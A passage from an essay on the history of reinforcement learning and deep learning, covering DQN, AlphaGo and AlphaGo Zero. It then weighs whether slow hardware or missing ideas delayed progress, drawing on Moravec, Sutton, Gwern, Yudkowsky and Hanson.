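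In 2009 and 2010, Hamid Maei and colleagues developed temporal-difference methods with proofs of convergence for either judging a fixed strategy with a nonlinear function or improving a strategy with a linear one. The proofs did not cover improving a strategy with a nonlinear network, which is what DQN would later do.

### DQN

Researchers also gained a shared set of test problems. The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues described in a 2013 paper, let learning programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console with 128 bytes of memory. The games were varied, easy to simulate and hard enough to be interesting. Bellemare's group tested linear methods on these games, using ready-made visual features.

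Mnih and colleagues, at DeepMind, took TD-Gammon as their starting point. They asked whether two decades of better hardware, together with modern networks and learning algorithms that could handle more data, would now allow significant progress. Riedmiller was one of them. Their program, DQN, repeated these steps:

1. Shrink each frame of 210 by 160 colour pixels to 84 by 84 grey ones, and stack the last four frames. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving.
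2. Pick a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. ε starts at 1, falls to 0.1 over the first million frames and stays there, so the program never stops exploring.
3. Repeat the chosen action for four frames, then store the step (the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation) in a replay memory that holds the most recent million frames.
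4. Draw 32 stored steps at random and compute a target y for each.
5. Adjust the weights by backpropagation to reduce the squared error between the targets and the network's estimates.

The target and the loss (the error that training reduces) are:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

loss = (y − Q(s, a))²

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount per step, and Q(s, a) is the network's estimate for action a in situation s. The maximum is over all actions a′ in the next situation s′. For example, if the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next action has an estimated value of 5, the target is 5.5. If the game has ended, the target is just r.

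The network had two convolutional layers, with 16 filters of 8 by 8 and 32 filters of 4 by 4, then a layer of 256 units and one output per action. It used ReLU, like AlexNet. The layer sizes imply about 680,000 weights, roughly 80 times as many as the 40-unit TD-Gammon network and about 1% of AlexNet's. DQN also used Krizhevsky's GPU code for convolutions, and it cropped the screen to a square only because that code required square images.

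The program trained on 10 million frames of each of seven games. During training, it counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, so that one step size would suit games with very different scoring. The settings were the same for all seven games, except that in Space Invaders the program repeated each action for three frames instead of four, because the blinking lasers were invisible at four.

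The table gives average scores. The human score is the median for an expert after about two hours of play on each game.

| Game | Best earlier learning method | DQN (2013) | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

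DQN beat the expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It was far behind on Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues say require longer-term strategy. They report that DQN beat all earlier approaches on six games. The count is six rather than seven because of HyperNEAT, a method the table leaves out, which evolves networks by random variation and selection. HyperNEAT's best single game of Space Invaders scored 1,720, compared with 1,075 for DQN's best. But HyperNEAT's strategies relied on the game unfolding exactly the same way each time, while DQN's had to cope with some random actions.

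The 2015 version added a second copy of the network, the target network, which computes the targets. The program updates its main network continually but copies the new weights into the target network only at intervals, so the targets stay fixed between copies. This applies Riedmiller's idea with less computation, since the program does not have to go through its whole memory between copies. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that this DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on more than half of them. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and bounce the ball around behind the bricks.

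DeepMind also tested DQN without replay, without the target network and without either. Parr reproduces the scores from slides by David Silver of DeepMind.

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

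Replay alone did better than the target network alone on every game except Seaquest. In Breakout, replay accounts for most of the rise in score from 3 to 317. So replay was the more important of the two parts, and it had been in print for two decades, although DQN used it on a scale that takes about 7 gigabytes of memory at one byte per pixel. Adding the target network to replay multiplied scores by between 1.2 and 3.5. These results show what DQN needed, but later programs used other methods to keep learning stable without replay.

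DQN was still not guaranteed to converge, though Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in their 2013 experiments. Parr says that surprisingly little had changed in this respect since TD-Gammon, and that training still took huge amounts of data. However, researchers had become more willing to try reinforcement learning on hard problems.

### AlphaGo

Go was a harder test because a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Searching many moves ahead was impractical without a good way to judge positions, and nobody had written a value function for Go that worked well.

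Monte Carlo methods got around this problem by judging a position from the number of wins in many quick, partly random games played from it to the end. Bernd Brügmann tried this for Go in 1993. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, developed the idea into Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a growing tree of moves with their results so far and plays more of these games from the promising ones. Programs of this type reached strong amateur level.

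Neural networks for Go were also old. In 1994 Nicol Schraudolph, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski published a network that learned to judge Go positions by temporal-difference learning. They and others used convolutional networks to judge positions, but reached only a weak amateur level on small boards. In 2008, four years before Ilya Sutskever's work on AlexNet, he and Vinod Nair trained convolutional networks to predict experts' moves.

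*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo combined these lines of research. AlphaGo used two kinds of deep convolutional network. A policy network gave a probability for each legal move, and a value network estimated who would win. DeepMind trained them in three stages.

First, a 13-layer policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions on an internet Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from another group.

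Next, a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the program made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, a method Ronald Williams had published in 1992. The new network beat the first one in more than 80% of games. Without search, it won 85% of games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

Finally, the value network learned to predict the winner. When it trained on complete human games it memorised them, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result. The error was 0.19 on training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each, which changed the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. DQN's replay memory dealt with a similar problem, but here the remedy was far more data, which took a lot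 of compute to generate.

During a game, AlphaGo searched a tree of possible moves. At each position in the tree it followed the move with the highest sum of two numbers:

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. For a move with P = 0.4, the bonus u is proportional to 0.4 at first and to 0.1 after three tries. The search therefore began with moves the policy network rated as probable, then relied increasingly on results. At each new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

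The first policy network, trained on human moves, worked better inside the search than the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a wider range of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

Running on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A distributed version with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. AlphaGo therefore did not need the large cluster to overtake every other Go program, but it did need fast chips, because its policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, compared with 2 microseconds for the simple function that chose moves in playouts.

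In October 2015 the larger version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Experts had thought this was at least a decade away. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo learned from millions of human moves before it played against itself. Its successor, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), started from random play and was given only the rules. It combined the separate policy and value networks into one with both outputs, and it used no playouts. The network used residual connections, a 2015 design in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, making very deep networks easier to train.

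The main change in AlphaGo Zero was to train the network on the results of its own search. For each move in self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which usually led to a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then shifted the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its value estimate towards the result of the game. A better network made the next searches stronger, and those gave it better moves to learn from. Tesauro had expected that games without dice would need some other source of variety. AlphaGo Zero got this by choosing some of its self-play moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had tried them.

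After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. It played on four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while the older version had used 48. DeepMind (2017) attributes most of this gain in strength and efficiency to the change in the algorithm.

However, training took much more hardware than the four TPUs the finished program needed to play. Each self-play move took about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasts about 200 moves, playing 4.9 million games one after another would take about 12 years, so DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at a time to finish in three days. The better algorithm reduced the computation needed to play, but it depended on an amount of self-play that few organisations could have afforded.

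AlphaZero, a more general version, then used the same algorithm to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. This settled the old question of whether learning by self-play worked only for backgammon by showing that it also worked for other games, though the successful method for chess and Go combined it with tree search and far larger networks.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train large language models. They reward a model for answers that people prefer or that a program finds correct, such as the solution to a maths problem, and training makes answers like these more likely.

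### What each system inherited

The table separates the parts that each system took over from those it added.

| System | Inherited | New |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program (1955) | Look-ahead with scored positions (Claude Shannon, 1950); a checkers program (Christopher Strachey, 1952) | Learning the weights of the score from later positions and self-play |
| TD-Gammon (1991) | Self-play; backpropagation; temporal-difference learning (1988); Neurogammon's features (1989) | A multilayer network that reached expert level this way |
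| DQN (2013) | Q-learning (Christopher Watkins, 1989); replay (1992); the loss from neural fitted Q-iteration (2005); convolutional layers, ReLU and AlexNet's GPU code | Learning visual features and action values together from raw screens, in small random batches |
| DQN (2015) | The 2013 system; the idea of holding targets fixed (2005) | A target network, copied at intervals |
| AlphaGo (2015) | Learning from wins and losses (1992); playouts (1993); value networks for Go (1994); tree search (2006); networks that predict moves (2008) | A value network good enough for full-sized Go, and a search that combined it with a policy network and playouts |
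| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaGo's tree search and self-play; residual connections (2015) | The search as teacher; one network for moves and values; no human games |

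## The view that hardware lagged

AlphaGo Zero relied on a kind of tree search that was 11 years old, and DQN's basic learning method was more than twice that age. People who blame slow computers for the delay build their case on this pattern. Their argument has four premises:

1. Researchers had published the essential ideas by the early 1990s.
2. On the computers of that time, the ideas failed or looked weak.
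3. The same ideas won once computing became cheap.
4. Several groups then succeeded at almost the same time.

The last premise matters because a new idea usually starts with one group, while cheaper chips reach everyone at once. Between 2009 and 2012, groups at Stanford, IDSIA and Toronto trained large networks on graphics cards with striking results. But these groups read one another's papers, so a good idea could have spread among them nearly as quickly as a new chip.

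### Moravec's forecasts

Long before these successes, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too weak. He based one estimate on human vision. The eye handles about ten images a second, each of about a million points, and he guessed that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each image, or 10,000 operations a second. A PDP-10, the usual machine in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He cut this figure to about 100,000 to allow for more selective programs, but a separate estimate for the whole brain came to about a million.

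Moravec compared AI to flight, which is very hard with a weak engine. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. In his view, slow machines forced AI researchers to look for efficient methods that might not exist, while fast machines would let them compare rival methods by experiment.

He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy the power of a human brain by about 1986. This forecast failed. He thought $1,000 already bought a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, but by his own later figures, a workstation of roughly PDP-10 speed still cost about $10,000 in the mid-1980s.

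In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), roughly 100 times his 1976 figure. He reasoned that robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS to match the retina, and that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. He expected cheap machines to reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

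He also attributed AI's slow progress to a lack of computing power. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but by his account a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, because laboratories used the gains to buy cheaper machines for more people. A machine of about 1 MIPS cost millions of dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 in 1990. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

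Computer chess is Moravec's best evidence, because companies such as IBM gave chess programmers time on their fastest machines during those decades. Chess programs improved steadily, from terrible play in the 1950s to IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec credits a few good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that programs could explore. However, chess programmers already had a method, searching ahead, that worked better as machines got faster, and it is less clear that vision researchers had one.

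John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", made this objection as soon as he read the 1976 essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and McCarthy called this "simply false". By Moravec's numbers, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to a single picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. McCarthy therefore proposed that researchers who knew how to do this could test their methods by running them slowly on one picture.

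This is a good objection to Moravec's argument as he stated it, but it applies only to running a finished program. AlexNet needs about 1.5 billion operations to classify a photograph. A machine doing a million operations a second could finish that in 25 minutes, if it had enough memory for the weights. Training AlexNet on the same machine would take about 15,000 years. A researcher in 1976 therefore had a computer fast enough to run a program that could recognise objects, but far too slow to train one.

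### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who set out temporal-difference learning in 1988, drew a general rule from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton 2019). He argues that researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed. Under that assumption, building in human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program over the few years of a typical project. Over a longer period, computing becomes so much cheaper that general methods overtake those built on human knowledge, provided they can use any amount of computation. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that meet this condition, and gives four cases.

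| Field | Approach built on human knowledge | What beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs that used the special structure of the game | Deep search on special hardware, in 1997 |
| Go | Expert knowledge that reduced the need for search | Search and self-play, about 20 years after chess |
| Speech | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, in a US defence agency's competition in the 1970s | Statistical models of sound sequences, and later deep learning |
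| Vision | Hand-designed features such as edges and simple solid shapes | Deep convolutional networks |

The rule helps explain why learning methods looked weak for so long. Moravec had noticed the same pattern in programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, good programs ran on computers of about 10 MIPS, used hand-made detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Anyone comparing the two approaches at 10 MIPS would have had good reason to prefer hand-made detectors.

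The same thing still happens to researchers. An essay reposted by the blog New Savanna (2026) describes a vision researcher at Oxford who spent months designing specialised architectures. In early 2021, a simple system that used far more computation beat them.

Vision only partly fits the rule, because convolution itself builds in knowledge about images. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task of recognising objects, so their model needed a lot of prior knowledge. They chose a convolutional network because it supplied some of that knowledge. Their method, which won in 2012, still used much less human knowledge than its rivals.

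### Old networks on new machines

In a part of his history titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", Schmidhuber says that the recent successes of deep learning used algorithms from the last millennium and would have been impossible without faster machines. One of his examples is Shun-Ichi Amari, who in 1967 proposed training networks with many layers by gradually correcting all the weights. Amari and a student trained a five-layer network with two layers of adjustable weights when computing was billions of times more expensive than it is now.

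Krizhevsky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper. They recall that backpropagation worked well for some tasks in the 1980s but disappointed its advocates, especially in networks with many layers. They argue that researchers were wrong to think such networks were too difficult to train from random starting weights, and that the networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

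This only partly supports the hardware view, since it includes data as well as computation. The AlexNet paper also says that the group could not have experimented with such large networks using the older squashing functions. If so, AlexNet needed at least one change in method as well as the hardware and data of 2012.

### The scaling hypothesis and its catch-22

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) extended the argument from past successes to future ones. Gwern was responding to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as the model before it. Its architecture dated from 2018, and it trained only by predicting the next piece of text from the internet. But it could pick up new tasks, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its input.

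Gwern distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis:

- **The strong version** is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on large and varied data.
- **The weak version**, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, is that size is necessary but researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each ability.

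Even the strong version applies only once somebody has found a scalable architecture, so it leaves open how long finding one takes. Gwern was sceptical in 2004, when no general algorithm seemed able to use extra computing power. He later changed his mind: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come". On this account, the hardware came first and led to the ideas.

Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, explains how that could happen. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive demonstrations on existing supercomputers years earlier, and these would have justified spending more. But finding the techniques took many failed attempts on those machines, and nobody would grant researchers access for that without a demonstration. Moravec had expected this in 1998, writing that owners of machines costing tens of millions of dollars would keep them for physical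 simulations, so AI would have to wait for cheaper ones. The catch-22 ended when an ordinary graphics card became fast enough for researchers to make many failed attempts on almost no budget. The two cards that trained AlexNet launched at about $500 each.

Gwern thinks the most general methods suffered most because they do worst at small scale. More specialised rivals beat them, they lost funding, and their poor record made any claim that future computers would make them work sound like wishful thinking. He therefore believes that inventing convolution or backpropagation decades earlier would have made little difference.

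The catch-22 had exceptions, such as Witbrock and Zagha's work on IBM's GF11. The argument also partly supports the view that ideas lagged, because it implies that researchers with the later methods would have succeeded on the earlier supercomputers.

### The growth of training compute

OpenAI counted the compute used to train well-known systems since 1959. Until 2012 it doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. From 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, and AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. A later count, with more systems and data up to February 2022, found a doubling time of about six months since 2012. That is about a fourfold increase each year, compared with more than tenfold at OpenAI's rate. For 2012 to 2017 alone, the later count found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure.

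The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that developers were still training larger models in early 2026 and had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Improvements were also coming increasingly from work after the initial training, including letting models compute for longer before they answer.

The trend before 2012 is hard to reconcile with Moravec's account of thirty years at 1 MIPS, because doubling every two years from 1959 to 1990 would have raised compute nearly 50,000-fold. A difference in measures may explain part of the gap. Moravec looked at the speed of a typical machine, while OpenAI counted the total arithmetic in selected results, which also rises if a program runs for longer. OpenAI's estimates for the early systems are also rough.

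Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in computing used for training after 2012. Schmidhuber estimates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. At that rate, the same money bought about ten times as much in 2017 as in 2012, which leaves a factor of 30,000 between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero unexplained. OpenAI attributes the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, and partly to specialised chips. So in 2012 there was a great deal of computing power that nobody was using to train neural networks. This fits the catch-22, since spending took off only after a cheap demonstration.

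### Which methods win, and when

Sutton's lesson is about which methods win in the long run, and he does not say how long that takes. On speech, he writes that the breakthrough came when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding that means could have taken one year or thirty, so his essay is compatible with ideas having lagged far behind hardware.

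Defenders of the hardware view can reply that falling prices do help predict when breakthroughs will happen. Moravec predicted in 1998 that AI progress would speed up as powerful computers became affordable, with machines in the range of a lizard or a mouse arriving in the 2010s. Gwern points out that AlexNet was trained in 2012 on a computer that cost perhaps $1,500. This roughly fits Moravec's prediction, but he was predicting when computers would equal brains in raw power, not when a network would recognise photographs, and his earlier forecast had been wrong by decades. Gwern also says he knows of nobody who made a quantitative prediction of what GPT-3 would be able to do.

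In *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), an unnamed researcher at one of the main industry laboratories described progress as almost entirely limited by hardware and data. The researcher thought that if the hardware and data of 2017 had existed in the mid-1950s, the field would have reached its 2017 state within ten to twenty years, rather than the roughly sixty it took. This is one person's guess, but it suggests that even a firm believer in the hardware view would allow a decade or two for working out the methods.

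### The ideas that never won

The premise that the ideas were already in print suffers from selection bias. Researchers publish so many ideas that anyone who looks back from AlexNet will find old papers containing its parts. Most old ideas did not succeed when computers became faster, and a history written this way leaves them out. Schmidhuber remarks that a history of AI written in the 1980s would have emphasised theorem proving and expert systems, while one written in the early 2000s would have put more weight on support vector machines and simulated evolution. He wonders what kind of history people will prefer in 20 years.

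In his 1976 essay, Moravec was right that AI needed far more computing power, but he planned to use it to run programs in versions of Lisp and Algol, not to train neural networks. He designed a system of up to a million linked processors for this, and thought high-level programming languages were probably the quickest route to human equivalence. Anyone who had funded this design would have built the wrong system, at least at first.

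Gwern accepts that ideas were plentiful. He argues that researchers lacked the computing power to tell the good ones from the bad. This is plausible, but it makes the hardware view difficult to refute, because its defenders can explain any missing method by saying that nobody had the computing power to run the necessary experiments.

One can still look for ideas that came late but needed little compute to test. OpenAI lists several notable results that needed little compute, including the variational autoencoder of December 2013, a network that learns to generate new examples like the ones it trained on. OpenAI puts its training compute at less than 0.0000055 petaflop/s-days, about a thousandth of AlexNet's. A workstation of the early 1990s, at 10 million FLOP per second, would have needed up to 18 months to train it. At Schmidhuber's rate of progress, a similar machine ten years later would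 have finished in less than a week, so slow computers do not directly explain why the method took another decade to appear. Gwern could answer that few people were working on neural networks in those years because earlier failures on slow machines had driven the rest away.

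## The view that ideas lagged

The compute a task needs depends partly on the method. Computers that researchers found too slow in 1995 were too slow for the best methods of the time, but a better method might have run on the same hardware. People who believe ideas lagged think that many apparent hardware shortages were gaps in knowledge.

IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the modern chess program Stockfish reaches the same rating on a 486, an ordinary PC chip from 1994. Better algorithms had the same effect as about a hundred times more compute, or ten years of hardware progress. So a 1994 PC could have played at world-champion level if somebody had known how to program it. But it was easier to find out how on later machines, because programmers could test each change much faster.

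### Rising supply and falling requirements

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, makes the general argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He says that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most things people can) depends on three quantities: the computing power available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. In his account, available power rises over time while required power falls, and AGI arrives when the two meet, but forecasters can plot only the available power.

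Suppose a task takes 10²⁰ operations with the best current method and a laboratory can afford 10¹⁶. If hardware becomes ten times cheaper every five years and methods stay the same, the laboratory has to wait 20 years. If better methods also cut the requirement tenfold every five years, the wait is ten years. Anyone who looked only at hardware prices would credit hardware with the whole advance.

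The compute needed for a given result does fall in practice. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than in 2012, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in what models can do.

Yudkowsky's main historical example is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations a second, his estimate for the human brain, and that human-level AI would arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but no one had built human-level AI by then.

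A defender of the hardware view can answer that Moravec counted only the computation needed to run a brain and left out the much larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky replies that nobody in 1988 could have known training would need so much. Most AI programs of the time did not learn from huge numbers of examples, so the need arose only when the field later adopted a method that did.

He also argues that before deep learning, researchers had no standard way to turn much more compute into much better results. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Yudkowsky says the team did not train one large model, the obvious choice today, because wider networks helped little at the time and deeper ones "simply didn't work". The second claim is too strong, because in 2010 Cireşan's group trained a deep network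 with plain backpropagation once it had a fast chip and enough deformed images of digits.

Yudkowsky also disputes the assumption that better methods reduce the compute needed for every task at a steady rate. A 2020 forecast for the funder Open Philanthropy assumed that the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. At that rate, he says, methods from before 2017 should match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with only about twice its compute. Methods from 2006 should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He finds both implausible, though he did not run either test. If an old method stops improving at some level of skill, more compute cannot substitute for the missing idea.

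Yudkowsky's own forecasts had mixed accuracy. He thought the 2020 report's median date for AGI, around 2050, was too late, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of the report, agrees that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. But the review also says the report was right about scaling and many of its critics were wrong. Yudkowsky had guessed that a larger version of GPT-3 would level off at about the ability of a GPT-4. Later models have gone far beyond that, although their developers changed the training as well as the size.

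### Hardware overhang

If ideas lag behind hardware, unused computing power builds up. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes the case in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody writes the software. The first such system could then quickly become many. If the software comes first instead, people have to wait for machines cheap enough to run it widely.

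Writers use the term loosely. *Computing Overhang* defines it as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently, while *Taboo “compute overhang”* distinguishes several meanings, including how much algorithms could still improve after the first AGI. In all of these uses, computers could do far more than current algorithms allow.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined what this means for forecasts like Moravec's, which assume that the software will follow within about two decades once human-level processing power is cheap. If the software takes longer, hardware will keep improving, and the software will run on much more powerful machines when it is finally discovered. In a blog post on the same argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg says that runaway AI progress would therefore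 probably be slower and more predictable if it came early than if it came late.

The jump in training compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero looks like a small example of an overhang. But it does not show why AlexNet came as late as it did, because Gwern's catch-22 also predicts such a jump after a cheap demonstration.

Some new methods also cannot run on old hardware, even slowly. *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that older 32-bit processors can use at most 4 gigabytes of memory, which rules out larger models. Neural-network chess programs lose more strength on slow machines than traditional ones do, so the chess result probably overstates the overhang for neural networks.

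### The dispute with Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky began a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world in weeks or hours. The answer depends partly on what limits progress. An AI that needed only better algorithms might find them overnight, but one that needed more hardware would have to buy or build it.

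Yudkowsky thought algorithms mattered far more than hardware. His rough guess was that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human one, and that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from that goal. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements. He wrote that most AI successes come "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously".

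*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, sides with Hanson on compute. The reviewer argues that the most important thing about AlexNet was its GPU code, and that anyone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been extremely surprised by how much compute AI used from 2012 to 2020. Even a startup that is frugal by modern standards buys hardware that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008. But the reviewer thought that by 2023 algorithms and data held back the richest laboratories more than compute did.

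Hanson was right that old methods would win on cheaper hardware, but he favoured the wrong one. He did not foresee deep learning, and he thought highly of Cyc, a project to enter millions of facts about the world into a database by hand, which Yudkowsky correctly dismissed.

Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disagreed about whether ideas or hardware lagged. One imagined sending either modern chips or modern papers back to 2008, and thought the papers would have helped more, because people couldn't do much with extra compute until they had algorithms that could use it. Another pointed out that a language model can run on a laptop, so thinking takes little compute once somebody has found the right weights. Someone replied that models this small are much weaker than the best ones and that a laptop cannot train them.

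Yudkowsky later said that recent results had used so much compute because of the researchers' limitations, not because computer science required it. This makes his view as hard to refute as Gwern's, because whenever a large machine succeeds, he can say that a better algorithm would have succeeded on a small one.

Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* supports the hardware view, has recently put more weight on ideas. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, a 2025 interview published in Japanese, he says that more computing power is useful but not the core of intelligence. He thinks AI still needs breakthroughs, above all in learning from its own experience instead of from prepared data. Dwarkesh Patel, summing up his 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, takes Sutton to mean that language models cannot learn on the job and that no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new architecture.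 Ilya Sutskever has similarly spoken of a return to an "age of research". These views are consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, whose argument always depended on having a method that could make use of the computation.

### Cheap ideas that came late

Better evidence for an idea lag would be a method that computers could have run long before anyone proposed it. Several methods from around 2010 to 2014 seem to fit.

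One such idea concerns the random weights a network starts with. Suppose each unit adds up 100 weighted inputs. If the weights have a standard deviation (typical size) of 0.05, the signal halves at every layer, because √100 × 0.05 = 0.5, and after ten layers about a thousandth of it is left. With a standard deviation of 0.2 the signal doubles at every layer, and with 0.1 it keeps its size. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a rule for setting the standard deviation from the number of units in neighbouring layers. Applying the rule takes about one multiplication per weight, once, before training begins.

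ReLU addresses a related problem. The usual squashing function of the 1980s has a slope of at most 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies the correction by this slope at every layer. Unless large weights make up for it, ten layers shrink the correction about a millionfold. ReLU has a slope of 1 for any positive sum, and computing it takes only a comparison with zero. Fukushima had used it in 1969, but researchers showed its value for training deep networks only between about 2009 and 2011.

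Dropout needs only one random choice per unit at each training step, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that it roughly doubled the number of steps AlexNet needed.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in December 2014, sets the size of each weight's steps separately. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the rule is:

change in weight = −α · m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the step size, m is a running average of the rate at which the error changes with that weight, v is a running average of the square of that rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight whose rate is always 0.001 therefore moves about as far as one whose rate is always 1. Each update takes about a dozen operations per weight. Adam would have added about 30% to the computation for LeCun's zip-code network, which had 9,760 weights and used about 384,000 operations per image, turning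 a three-day run into a four-day one.

The variational autoencoder uses one network to compress an image into a few numbers and another to rebuild the image from them. For each number, the first network gives an average μ and a spread σ, and the program draws a random value z from the distribution they define. Backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw. In December 2013 Kingma and Max Welling got around this by writing z = μ + σ · ε, where ε is separate random noise. This requires one multiplication and one addition, and it makes z change smoothly with μ and σ, so backpropagation can reach the first network.

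OpenAI's estimates of training compute cover three of these methods. An early-1990s workstation running at 10 million FLOP per second would need 100 million days to do one petaflop/s-day of work. The last column is based on a workstation 100 times faster.

| Result | Petaflop/s-days | Days, early 1990s | Days, ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (2013) | Under 0.0000055 | Under 550 | Under 5.5 |
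| Word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers (2013) | Under 0.00045 | Under 45,000 | Under 450 |
| Adam (2014) | Under 0.0007 | Under 70,000 | Under 700 |
| Dropout (2012) | 0.0021 | 210,000 | 2,100 |

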